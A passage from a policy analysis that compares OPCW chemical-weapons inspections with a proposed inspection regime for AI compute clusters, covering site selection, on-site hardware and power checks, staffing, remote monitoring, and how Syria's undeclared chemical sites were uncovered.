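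The targeting is weaker than the OPCW expected. In its 2011 simulations, 54% of visits went to plants scoring 100 or more. Nearly all of the targeting comes from the division into pools. The median score in 2022 was 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, but within a pool, a plant's score hardly affected its chance of selection.

| A15 score | Share of the plants in pool A, 2022 | Share of the visits to pool A |
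|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to 99 | 49% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 37% | 42% |

Relative to its size, the lowest-scoring group received more visits than the highest-scoring group. This is probably because a plant only has to be in the top third of its own country to enter pool A. If a country has three unvisited plants, with scores of 1, 3 and 9, the one with 9 enters pool A alongside plants from other countries that score over 1,000. The country points then give it a large chance of a visit, because it is its country's only plant in the pool. So the rule that spreads visits among countries cancels much of the score's intended effect.

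The OPCW spreads its inspections across countries, though less widely than governments would like. They have asked it to inspect at least half, and if possible 60%, of the countries with inspectable industry each year. The 2022 plan covered 42 of 79 countries, or 53%. Governments also want no more than about eight years between inspections in any country.

The average is one visit in 32 years, but the frequency differs greatly between small and large countries. By 2022, three-quarters of the 79 countries had at most three unvisited plants in any pool, and over half had none left in pool A. Four countries had between 50 and 350 unvisited plants in each pool. Even at 20 first visits a year, inspectors would need 50 years to reach every plant in a country with 1,000 unvisited ones.

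Coverage also depends on the budget. Between April 2000 and the end of 2007, inspectors visited 521 of more than 4,560 OCPFs, or about 68 a year. From 2015 to 2019, the OPCW made 241 industry inspections of all kinds each year. The pandemic cut the number to about 80 in 2020 and 2021, and by 2024 it had recovered to 200. The OPCW (2025) has approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. If OCPFs receive 169 of the 241, as they did in 2015, the average interval between inspections of a site will fall to 26 years.

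Inspectors found no violations in those 521 early visits. This is reassuring about the plants, but it means nobody can check whether high-scoring plants are more likely to break the treaty than low-scoring ones. The OPCW can say only that the score agrees with its inspectors' judgement of which plants matter.

### An illustrative score for clusters

A cluster authority could build a similar score from the declaration form and from the lists that chip sellers, landlords and cloud firms supply. The version below is an illustration with invented weights, and it borrows the 1, 3 and 7 from the OPCW's formula.

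Cluster score = S × L × C × T

| Factor | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| S | Size in H100-equivalents | 1 from 400 to 999; 3 from 1,000 to 9,999; 7 from 10,000 |
| L | Speed of the links between machines | 3 if links faster than 300 gigabits per second join them all, otherwise 1 |
| C | Outside confirmation | 1 if a seller's or landlord's records match the declaration; 7 if no outside record exists |
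| T | Time since the last inspection | years since the last visit divided by three, up to a maximum of 1; 1 if there was none |

Here are four imaginary clusters with their scores:

| Cluster | S | L | C | T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University, 450 chips on slow links, never visited | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drug company's own premises, 600 chips, never visited | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Small cloud firm, 8,000 chips, visited a year ago | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
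| Small cloud firm, 8,000 second-hand chips, never visited | 3 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 63 |

The chemical formula lowers a huge plant's score because the plant is probably harder to turn to another purpose. There is no reason to lower a large cluster's score, since 50,000 chips can do everything that 5,000 can, and faster. Some very large clusters might not belong in the lottery. The world had at most 580 private clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a national authority would probably have few enough to visit them all every year. The OPCW similarly visits its Schedule 1 sites far more often than OCPFs.

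The factor for outside confirmation may be the most useful of the four, and the chemical formula has no equivalent. The OPCW's score depends almost entirely on what governments declare about their own plants, so a false declaration can lower the score of the plant that most needs a visit. An owner who declares 450 chips instead of 4,500 would still have the same trouble-free S of 1. But if a seller delivered the chips, its list would not match the declaration, and if nobody's records cover them, the score is seven times higher.

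Time since the last inspection matters more for clusters than for chemical plants. The OPCW takes ten years to restore a plant's full score after a visit. The illustration restores a cluster's full score after three years, because in that time the owner could replace every chip with faster ones and triple the cluster's computing power without any change visible from outside.

The formula does not include what an owner uses its chips for. The declaration form suggested for clusters has no question about this, and inspectors could not easily confirm an owner's answer.

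Any real weights would need testing. The OPCW re-sorted its product groups only after ten years of visits, and a new authority has no such experience. It does not know whether false declarations are more common among universities with forgotten machines or among cloud firms that buy second-hand. In its first few years, it would do better to keep the weights close together and use the visits to learn which factors go with errors.

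The authority also has to decide whether the lottery draws sites or owners. Suppose a university has twelve laboratories with 40 chips each. Under a rule that counts by owner, its 480 chips exceed a threshold of 400. If each laboratory is a separate entry, the university has twelve chances of a visit, while a bank with 480 chips in one room has one. Drawing the owner first and then one or two of its sites would treat the two alike. The OPCW's old two-step method did this with countries, but it suits owners better because the score can reflect everything the owner has.

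### A cap of 20 when most clusters are in two countries

The cap and the country points matter only under an international treaty, but they could matter a great deal there. Most AI computing power is in the United States, with China a distant second, though nobody knows whether private clusters follow the same pattern. Suppose the world has 4,000 clusters open to inspection, with 70% in one country, 10% in a second and 20 clusters in each of 40 others, and that the treaty copies the CWC's cap exactly.

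| | Clusters | Most visits allowed in a year | Average years between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country one | 2,800 | 20 | 140 |
| Country two | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 other countries together | 800 | 160 | 5 |

An inspectorate making 200 visits a year, as many as the OPCW made to industry in 2024, could reach all of these limits. The country with 70% of the clusters would then receive 20 of the 200 visits. Removing the cap alone would change little, because under country points that country would still be drawn only about 33 times in 200.

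Chemical plants are concentrated too. The Asian and Western groups of states, which have about 90% of OCPFs, received 83% of the visits planned for 2022. The bigger difference is that chips are easy to move. Shipping a few racks would cost far less than moving a chemical plant. A company that wanted to understate its computing power could put the extra machines in country one, where a visit comes once in 140 years, and connect to them from anywhere.

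One option is to keep the 5% and drop the ceiling of 20. Country one would then receive up to 143 visits a year and country two up to 23, and a cluster in either would wait less than 20 years on average for a visit. The total of 326 visits would take some 2,700 inspector-days at the OPCW's average of about eight per OCPF, compared with 2,223 for all its industry inspections in 2024. The government of country one might well refuse, since it would receive seven times as many foreign inspectors as under the CWC's ceiling. Another option is to have each country's own inspectors make the routine visits and an international team repeat a random sample of them. That would be cheaper and easier to negotiate, but it depends on national inspectors being honest in the countries with the most to hide.

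### Chance and targeting

A national authority can drop the cap and the country points and keep the rest of the design. It mainly has to decide how many visits to assign by score and how many at random.

The first reason to choose some sites at random is deterrence. If inspectors visit only the highest-scoring sites, the other owners can declare whatever they like without risking a visit, and an owner who knows the formula can work out which group it is in. The OPCW publishes its formula in full, so a plant making 9,900 tonnes can see that another 100 tonnes would cut its score by two-thirds. An owner of 1,000 chips could similarly avoid a higher band by declaring 990. A score that rises smoothly with size would remove the reward for staying just under a threshold, and some random visits would give every owner some chance of being inspected.

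Random visits deter more when they are more frequent. Suppose an owner replaces its chips every five years. At the OPCW's average inspection rate, the chance of at least one visit in that time is about 15%. To make lying unprofitable on average, the fine would have to be about seven times what the owner gains by it. If inspectors came once in five years on average, the chance would be 67% and a fine of one and a half times the gain would be enough. These figures assume that a visit always exposes a false declaration, so real fines would need to be higher.

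Random visits, unlike targeted ones, also let an authority estimate the share of all declarations that are false. The OPCW found over half of the declarations it checked in 2024 incomplete, but its lottery favours some plants over others, so that share is a poor guide to the rest. If an authority made 50 purely random visits to clusters and found five false declarations, it could estimate that between 3% and 22% of all declarations were false. That range is wide, but it would be the authority's first independent evidence of how far to trust the register.

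Owners and governments also accept random selection more readily, because a visit then implies no accusation that a hospital, for example, would have to explain to its board or to newspapers. That may be why the CWC's negotiators insisted on random selection, and why nomination points for suspicious plants were never adopted.

One strong argument for targeting inspections is that visits are scarce and most clusters are small. In a country with 145 declared clusters and 30 visits a year, choosing sites at random would reach each cluster about once every five years on average. A university with 450 chips would be inspected as often as a cloud firm with 8,000 chips that nobody else can confirm.

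A mixed scheme for this country might use 20 of the 30 visits for the 48 clusters with the highest scores and draw the other ten from the whole register with equal chances. Owners of clusters in the top third could then expect a visit about every two years, and the others about every 14 or 15. An owner in the lower group would still have a 30% chance of a visit within five years. At the OPCW's average, 30 visits would take about 250 inspector-days, which two or three people could manage with time left to prepare and write reports. Giving every owner an equal chance in the second draw matters more than the exact split, because equal chances make the results of that draw usable as an estimate.

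Saving travel is a reason to depart slightly from the lottery. On 54 trips in 2024, OPCW teams went straight from one inspection to another, and 42 of those trips stayed within a single country. For clusters, the cheapest second visit would often be to another tenant in the same rented hall. But if inspectors did this routinely, tenants in shared halls would receive far more visits than owners with their own premises. Inspectors could avoid this by combining visits only to sites the lottery has already picked.

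National inspectors can also visit a particular site because of a discrepancy or a tip, which under the CWC would take a challenge inspection. If a seller reports 800 chips and the owner declares 500 and cannot explain the difference, inspectors should go without waiting for a random draw. These visits need their own budget. If they came out of the 30 visits, a year with many tips could use up the ten random ones, and owners who attract no attention would have no reason to expect an inspector.

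## What inspectors can check on site

Inspectors who visit a cluster can check fairly reliably whether the owner declared the right number of chips, but finding out what the owner uses them for is much harder. Visits to ordinary chemical plants (OCPFs) have a similar limit, and the OPCW has had nearly three decades to work out what a short visit can achieve.

### A routine visit to a chemical plant

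The OPCW must give at least 120 hours' notice before its inspectors reach an OCPF, according to the UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Britain's national authority telephones the firm as soon as it receives the notice. Two to four inspectors usually come, escorted by two British officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. The team has up to 24 hours for the inspection and up to 24 more to write its report. It can ask to work through the night, but in practice tries to keep to the plant's normal hours.

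The inspectors arrive knowing little about the site, because the declaration does not explain how the plant works. The company first briefs them for up to three hours on its buildings, products and declared areas. The inspectors then agree a plan with the company and walk round. They can ask to see production plants, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and disused buildings, and the company may have to unlock doors for them. They also ask about corrosion-resistant reactors, vapour filters, gas detectors and the medicines in the first-aid room, since a paint factory, for example, would have to explain why it was equipped to handle very toxic vapours.

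For the rest of the visit, inspectors compare the previous year's declaration with production records, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. For an OCPF, the figures need to match only roughly. Inspectors check the number of plants, the product group and the band that total output falls into, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

A firm can protect its trade secrets through "managed access". It may clear unrelated papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area, or let them choose at random which filing cabinet to open. The British authority advises firms to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious. A firm that uses it must still show that it complies with the treaty. Before the inspectors leave, British officials check that they have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking no documents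 without the firm's consent.

OPCW inspectors rarely take samples. They did so in 6 of their 200 industry inspections in 2024 and in none in 2021 or 2022. Most sampling happens at Schedule 2 sites. The plant's own staff draw the sample while the inspectors watch, and the analysis normally takes place on site. Sampling usually requires two extra inspectors and about 20 square metres of laboratory space, which probably helps explain why it is rare.

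Inspectors can record three kinds of problem in the final report. For a small error, such as a wrong address or number of plants, the OPCW usually asks for a correction in the next declaration. An "issue requiring further attention" is a larger mistake, such as a plant missing from the declaration. An "uncertainty" means inspectors could not check the declaration, or could not rule out production of Schedule 1 chemicals, because the firm lacked records or denied inspectors access. In Britain, a firm that causes an uncertainty may face prosecution. A clean report means the declaration was about right and inspectors saw no sign of Schedule 1 chemicals. It is weaker evidence about what the plant made some months earlier, especially if nobody took samples.

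The OPCW's figures for 2024 show how much work this takes:

| Type of site | Inspections | Inspector-days | Inspector-days per visit | Time allowed for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 20.8 | no limit |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18.0 | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 9.8 | 24 hours |
| OCPF | 137 | 1,141 | 8.3 | 24 hours |

A Schedule 2 visit takes more than twice the effort of an OCPF visit. Inspectors go through three years of records instead of one, and they have to account for the listed chemical by weight, from what the site bought and made to what it used, sold and lost.

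### Checking the hardware

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a comparable visit to a data centre, in which American officials or private auditors would check that exported chips are still where the export licence allows. Beforehand, the owner would send a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors. On site, the inspectors would count the chips and compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also starts with a count by unique identifiers.

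A server can carry a matching sticker without containing a working chip. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of everyone they meet, examine labels for tampering and make sure the machines run. A stronger test is to have a powered-on chip identify itself with the secret key stored inside it, but that takes longer.

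Random sampling works well against large-scale fraud. Suppose an owner declares 1,000 H100s in 125 servers, and 12 of the servers are dummies. Inspectors who test 20 servers at random have an 89% chance of picking at least one dummy. If half the servers were dummies, inspectors would almost certainly find one in the first ten they tested.

An owner avoiding a reporting rule usually wants to seem to have fewer chips than are really there, whereas a smuggler wants to seem to have more. Checking the declared serial numbers would not reveal 300 undeclared chips. Inspectors should therefore count every AI server they can find, take their sample from the racks, and check that each sampled serial number is on the owner's list. They also need to see the rest of the building. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the building's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors from the International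 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do.

AI hardware can be harder to identify at small sites than at large ones. Scher and colleagues point out that racks and cooling equipment make a big data centre obvious. In a university's machine room, a few AI servers may stand among dozens of ordinary ones. The simplest solution is to ask the administrator to log in to each machine and list its chips.

The OPCW's 120 hours' notice is too short for anyone to remove a chemical reactor, but a few people with a lorry could take away 50 servers in that time, so clusters would need shorter notice. National inspectors have no border to cross and could give a day's notice, or none for a suspicious site.

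Inspectors can also check electricity records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes "power accounting", in which inspectors calculate how much electricity the declared chips should use and compare it with actual use. Fifty eight-chip H100 servers draw at most about 510 kilowatts. If the meter for their room shows a steady 700 kilowatts, the extra 190 could supply about 150 more chips, but it could also be going to cooling or ordinary servers on the same circuit, so the inspectors would have to trace the cables. A low reading proves nothing, because idle machines draw much less. But if the supplier's records show that demand halved the day after the inspectors gave notice, they would have reason to ask the owner why.

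Inspectors also need to check the network when the rule defines a cluster by the speed of its links. They can read the speed of each connection from the switches that join the machines, and follow the cables between racks. This shows whether the machines can work together on one job at the time of the visit, but an owner could add a faster link later.

| Check | What it proves | What the owner provides | What it may expose |
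|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and comparing serial numbers | how many chips are in the rooms the inspectors saw | the list of serial numbers, a rack map, access to every room | tenants' names on labels, but no customer data |
| Testing that machines run | that the chips are real | an administrator, and a pause in some jobs | names of running jobs, if they are on the screen |
| Reading network speeds | whether the machines can work together | a network plan, access to the switches | a layout that would help a hacker |
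| Comparing power use | whether there may be more equipment than the owner declared | meter readings, a wiring plan | how busy the owner is, and when |
| Reading usage records | who used how many chips and for how long, if the records are honest | job logs and bills | names of users and customers, and sometimes their projects |

The first four checks reveal little about the work being done, and an owner can reduce that further by covering labels and clearing screens. The main problem is evidence that leaves the site. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to take photographs marked with the time and place and upload them to a government database. An OPCW team, by contrast, takes away only what the firm agrees to release. For a hospital or a shared hall, the OPCW's rule seems better. OPCW inspectors can also leave a document at the plant in a container that both sides have sealed, which preserves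 the evidence without copying it.

### Checking what the machines do

If a rule requires owners to report only the size of their clusters, inspectors need to check only that. If it also covers training runs above a certain size, they must find out what the chips have been doing. A finished computation leaves nothing behind on the chip, so inspectors depend on records, whereas those at a chemical plant can test for traces of a forbidden substance.

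Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud firms calculate each customer's computing by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the time in use and the share of peak speed that the job achieved. For example, 400 H100s that run for 30 days at 40% of their peak perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A private owner can make the same calculation from the logs of the software that assigns jobs to machines, but the owner also controls those logs. A cloud firm's bills give some protection against false records because customers would notice errors, but a drug company that uses its own machines has no customers to check its records. Inspectors could at least compare the logs with the electricity records. If the logs show the cluster idle for ten days while it drew full power, they are false or incomplete.

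To protect customers, the owner could replace their names with numbers and keep the key on site. Inspectors would see, for example, that user 14 had 400 chips for a month, and would ask about that user only if the user's total came near the threshold. They could also choose a few weeks of logs at random, as OPCW inspectors choose a filing cabinet.

Inspectors may be able to detect training from power use, without any records from the owner. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second, so power demand rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter on a building's supply can detect this rhythm. The rhythm drifts as machines slow down or heat up, so the paper uses a method from sonar for tracking a tone that changes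 frequency. The method divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how much each frequency stands out in each piece. It then searches across the pieces for the strongest signal whose frequency changes only gradually. If that signal is strong enough, the method classifies the recording as training.

The method was tested on simulated recordings because none from a real data centre were available. In each simulation, one job took 90% of the peak power and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The main job was either training or inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The method was set to raise a false alarm in 1% of the inference cases and tried on 200 recordings of each kind. It caught every training run when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96% at the greatest drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% with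 no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. Attempts to hide training mostly failed or required extra computing.

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The half-hourly records that electricity suppliers commonly keep would be too infrequent, so the authority would have to install its own meter.

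These results are promising, but real error rates could be quite different. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from work based on published measurements, but they built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against recordings. With 288 five-minute periods in a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would also mean about three alarms daily at an innocent site. Combining a day's readings into one test cut this to 3 alarms in 2,000 simulated days. An authority that ran this combined test daily on 145 clusters would still have about 80 false alarms a year.

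The method also detects training only indirectly, by its rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk inference, repetitive programs unrelated to AI, or the chips' own power management can produce a similar rhythm. Nor can the method measure the size of a run, which an inspector would need to apply a rule with a threshold for training runs. Most owners of private clusters train models openly, so the authority would learn nothing new from an alarm.

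The simulations are a poor match for a shared university cluster, which may run dozens of jobs with no dominant one. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, found that queued jobs fill the gaps that inference leaves, so total power varies less, although quick rises and falls remain. Both effects would probably make a single run harder to pick out.

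Baker and colleagues look at stronger methods, including chips that keep signed records of their work, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between machines, and trusted computers that re-run parts of a training job to see whether the results match. They estimate that these methods could eventually verify quite detailed rules, but many of the devices do not exist yet, and current chips' security features are probably not robust enough. They also limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users.

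They see more immediate promise in interviews and whistleblower protection, because large projects involve so many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4. OPCW visits also include interviews, and the report form has a place to list them. A 400-chip cluster, though, may have only two administrators who know what runs on it, and they could keep a secret much more easily than a large team.

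### Staff for 150 visits

Making 150 cluster visits a year would take about 1,250 inspector-days at the OPCW's rate of 8.3 per "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). A room with 50 servers would probably take less time to inspect than a chemical plant, and a hall with 1,000 servers would probably take more.

The number of inspectors needed depends on how many days each spends on site. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the OPCW has about 100 inspectors, who logged 3,530 inspector-days in 2024, or about 35 days each, including work on old chemical weapons and special missions. At that rate, 150 cluster visits would need 35 inspectors. But OPCW staff travel the world and also train for emergencies. Thirteen national inspectors could do the same work if each spent 100 days a year on site.

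International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, so paying 13 of them would cost $1 million to $1.7 million annually. Thirteen senior AI engineers, at $500,000 to $3 million each, would cost $6.5 million to $39 million. Technicians would be enough for a rule that covers only cluster size. If the rule also covers training runs, the authority could hire one or two engineers to examine the few cases technicians cannot resolve. It could also do without the OPCW's seven-year limit on service, under which a team of 13 would have to replace about two people every year.

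### Watching from a distance

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that treaties that rely on an institution's inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as treaties in which states inspect each other. The IAEA, for instance, leaves cameras and seals at nuclear sites between visits.

Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to do this with chips:

- Fixed cameras can watch the machine room. Each should be in view of another, so that nobody can cover one unseen.
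- Staff can carry a camera round while an inspector tells them by video where to go. To show that the picture is live, the inspector asks for something unexpected, such as holding up a code.
- The authority can ask the owner to send in a particular chip within 24 to 48 hours, and then return it.
- Trusted servers can measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal, which limits how far away it can be. A worldwide network of such servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

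They rate video as less effective than a visit, partly because AI can now generate convincing fake footage in real time. Requesting a chip or timing its response confirms that a declared chip exists and is in the right place, but an owner who declared too few chips would pass both tests. Only cameras and power meters could reveal extra machines, and only in rooms where someone has installed them.

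Permanent monitoring equipment makes sense at large sites. An inspector who earns $130,000 and spends 100 days a year on site costs $1,300 a day, so a visit of 8.3 inspector-days costs about $10,800 in pay. Cameras and a fast power meter could pay for themselves at a site that would otherwise get a visit every year. Visiting a university cluster every five years costs about $2,200 a year, so monitoring equipment there would have to cost less than that, including repairs and someone to deal with the alarms.

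A university's server room is also difficult to monitor. Students and technicians come and go, and the same room may hold the payroll system and another department's patient data. A camera would record all of these people just to monitor a few racks. The power meter would measure everything in the room unless an electrician gave the AI servers their own circuit. A video call with the administrator between visits would take an hour or two of staff time on each side and require no monitoring equipment in the room. The call would reveal that a university had bought another 200 chips and forgotten to declare them, though it would not expose a determined liar.

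## How undeclared chemical sites have come to light

All 200 industry inspections that the OPCW made in 2024 were at sites that governments had already declared. Such inspections can expose errors in a declaration, but inspectors could visit every declared site and still not know how many sites had gone undeclared.

A chemical site can go undeclared because its owner has never heard of the rule, because a government filed late or made a mistake, or because someone is hiding it. Owners who have never heard of the rule have no reason to hide their sites, so their invoices and customs forms will usually reveal them to anyone who checks. Late governments are even easier to notice, since the OPCW knows who its 193 members are. About a quarter of those that file miss the yearly deadline. The OPCW reported that at the end of 2024 one member had still not submitted its initial declaration, which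 is due 30 days after joining. A government that files on time but leaves out a factory is much harder to spot.

### Comparing exporters with importers

The OPCW can catch some omissions from The Hague by comparing governments' trade reports. Each year governments report how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical their firms exported to and imported from each country, and the two countries' figures should match. If Brazil reports exporting 100 tonnes of a chemical to Spain and Spain reports importing none from Brazil, a Spanish importer may have failed to file, or the chemical may never have arrived.

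In practice the two sides' declarations usually disagree. Governments declared 1,613 transfers of these chemicals for 2023, and 807 of them exceeded the declaration thresholds. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of those 807 (70%), involving 89 countries.

The OPCW did not publish how many of the 567 had an innocent cause, but most may well have, because ordinary trade easily produces mismatches. If a ship leaves Brazil on 20 December and reaches Spain in mid-January, its cargo appears in Brazil's figures for one year and Spain's for the next, which creates two mismatches although nothing is missing. If a Dutch trader handles the sale, Brazil may name the Netherlands as the destination while Spain names Brazil as the origin. Countries also exempt mixtures up to different concentrations, a cause that the OPCW itself names, and the resulting mismatches can be large. For 200 tonnes of a solution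 that is one-quarter Schedule 3 chemical, a country that exempts mixtures of up to 30% reports nothing, while one that exempts them only up to 10% reports 50 tonnes.

To settle a mismatch, officials have to check the individual shipments behind the yearly totals. The OPCW can ask both governments, which then ask their firms for the invoice, the customs entry and the carrier's receipt. Those papers should quickly resolve differences over dates, routes and concentrations. The remaining cases are more interesting, such as an importer who received the chemical and never declared it, or a cargo that left one country but has no customs entry in the other. An official with little time would probably start where the exporter's figure is higher than the importer's every year, because some of the chemical may be going missing.

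Mismatches are rare when both governments report each shipment separately. For Schedule 1 chemicals, both must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer, and both had notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers for 2023. Counting together also keeps mismatches small. China and Japan jointly dig up and destroy the chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China, and by the end of 2024 China had declared 153,677 of them and Japan 153,665, a difference of 12. Either method would be costly to apply to Schedule 3 chemicals, of which about 569,000 tonnes crossed borders in 2023.

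The comparison also covers only the listed chemicals. Governments don't report trade in unlisted organic chemicals, so the comparison cannot reveal an undeclared OCPF, though OCPFs are by far the largest class of site. It doesn't cover sales within a country either. Seven governments declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three countries outside the treaty, which have no duty to send the OPCW import figures.

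### What Syria left out

Comparing trade figures works best when most people are trying to report truthfully, and Syria is the best-documented case of a government that was not. It joined the treaty in the autumn of 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). The declared chemicals left the country for destruction in 2014, and the OPCW has since verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

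The OPCW has never been able to confirm that Syria's list was complete. Its Declaration Assessment Team began looking for gaps and contradictions in 2014, and recorded each one as an "outstanding issue" until Syria explained it. The team raised 26 issues and had resolved seven by the end of 2024. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

After repeated questioning, Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities, activities involving six more warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions. The OPCW credits these additions to the team's work on gaps and inconsistencies, but does not say what evidence prompted each one.

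Chemical attacks gave stronger evidence that Syria was hiding weapons. In April 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country, government forces used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, along with all its remaining weapons. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights under the treaty.

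A special decision of 2016 required the OPCW to inspect two sites of Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre twice a year, with access to every room. In November 2018 its inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical in samples from one of them, in Barzah. By November 2024, after eight more rounds of inspections, the Syrian authorities had still not given the OPCW enough information to close the matter.

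After Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, the new government let the OPCW search much more widely. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the monthly report for May, lists over 100 further locations that may have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had by then visited more than 20 locations, at least four of which might need to be declared.

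In August 2025, experts who had worked for the former Syrian government told the OPCW that 75 undeclared cylinders were at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the new authorities to keep them there, but the security situation delayed a visit until 27 January 2026. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the inspectors found 14 empty storage containers and no cylinders. Syrian officials told them the next day that the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up in a local scrapyard. Inspectors went there and saw parts that may have come from the cylinders.

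The largest find came in May 2026, when a team visited undeclared locations on the northern coast and in central Syria and found dozens of bombs and rockets, some chemicals and thousands of pages of documents. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type that struck Ghouta in 2013. Syrian teams had been searching alongside the inspectors for months. Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered* reported that the find included more than 70 rockets and bombs, plus raw ingredients for sarin.

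In June Syria declared another production facility, a newly discovered chemical for making nerve agents, and two storage sites for what the teams had found. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

| What turned up | What brought it to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities, agents and munitions in the 20 amendments | The assessment team's questions, 2014 to 2024 | Syria added them to its declaration |
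| A Schedule 2 chemical at Barzah | An inspection in November 2018 | Still unexplained in November 2024 |
| Two warfare agents in buried barrels | Samples from August 2025 and January 2026 | The OPCW sent Syria the results |
| 75 cylinders near Aleppo | Interviews with former officials, 2025 | Gone before inspectors arrived |
| Bombs, rockets and chemicals | A joint search with the new government, May 2026 | Syria declared them, and the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs |

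The OPCW knew early on from questions and samples that something was wrong, but finding the weapons took people who knew where to look and a government that would let them talk. By June 2026, Syria's new authorities had supported 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages. By October they had submitted about 100,000 documents, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, a report by Syria's state news agency (Jeles, 2026).

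Even this may not produce a complete list. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect a fully accurate declaration, partly because Israeli airstrikes have complicated the search. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reports that in early November 2026 inspectors were still finding what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

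Russia disagrees about the years before 2024. Its representative accused the OPCW of artificially dragging out the dispute for more than ten years, according to an automatic transcript of a Security Council meeting in September (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The bombs and rockets that Assad's government had not declared are good evidence against that accusation.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

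The treaty's own tool for hidden sites is the challenge inspection. The accused government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of the request, but only if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

Once the team has landed, the government has 12 hours to start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It must take the inspectors to the perimeter within 36 hours and let them inside within 108. The accused can therefore have five days between the first notice and the inspectors' entry. A routine visit to an ordinary plant also comes with five days' notice, but here the inspectors will have a record of the traffic leaving the site.

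No state had used this right by October 2025, even though the United States, for instance, has publicly accused Russia and Iran of breaking the treaty. Diplomats and arms-control specialists have offered several explanations, but there is a counterargument to each.

One obstacle is that an inspection request must name a place. In February 2026 five European governments told the OPCW that someone had poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, with a toxin called epibatidine. They based this on samples from his body, which can identify a poison but not the laboratory it came from, so the samples did not give them a place to name. This obstacle did not apply to Syria's research centre, whose address was well known.

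An accuser also has to explain its concern, which may give away a spy or an intercepted call. But the treaty calls for the information behind the concern, not proof, and a government could often base a request on satellite pictures, trade records or published research.

Governments may also fear that inspectors will find nothing and so clear a guilty state. Five days is long enough to empty a small laboratory, but chemicals are difficult to remove completely. Samples from the Syrian barrels still showed a warfare agent and its breakdown product, even though the barrels had deteriorated underground. The record of lorries leaving the site would also be evidence.

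Another worry is that an accused state can retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's defence laboratories, though managed access would protect most of the secrets there. Some specialists would like states to use challenge inspections for minor doubts, so that a request no longer amounts to an accusation of war crimes. This becomes harder with each year that passes without a request, because the first one will attract enormous attention.

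Finally, a government can take a gentler route by asking another for clarification, with an answer expected within ten days, or by inviting the OPCW onto its own territory, as Ukraine has done three times. Both options depend on the cooperation of whoever controls the site. The response to allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war shows their limits. The parties have been exchanging views under the Council's supervision, and by March 2026 the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more. Its Director-General told the Council that staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

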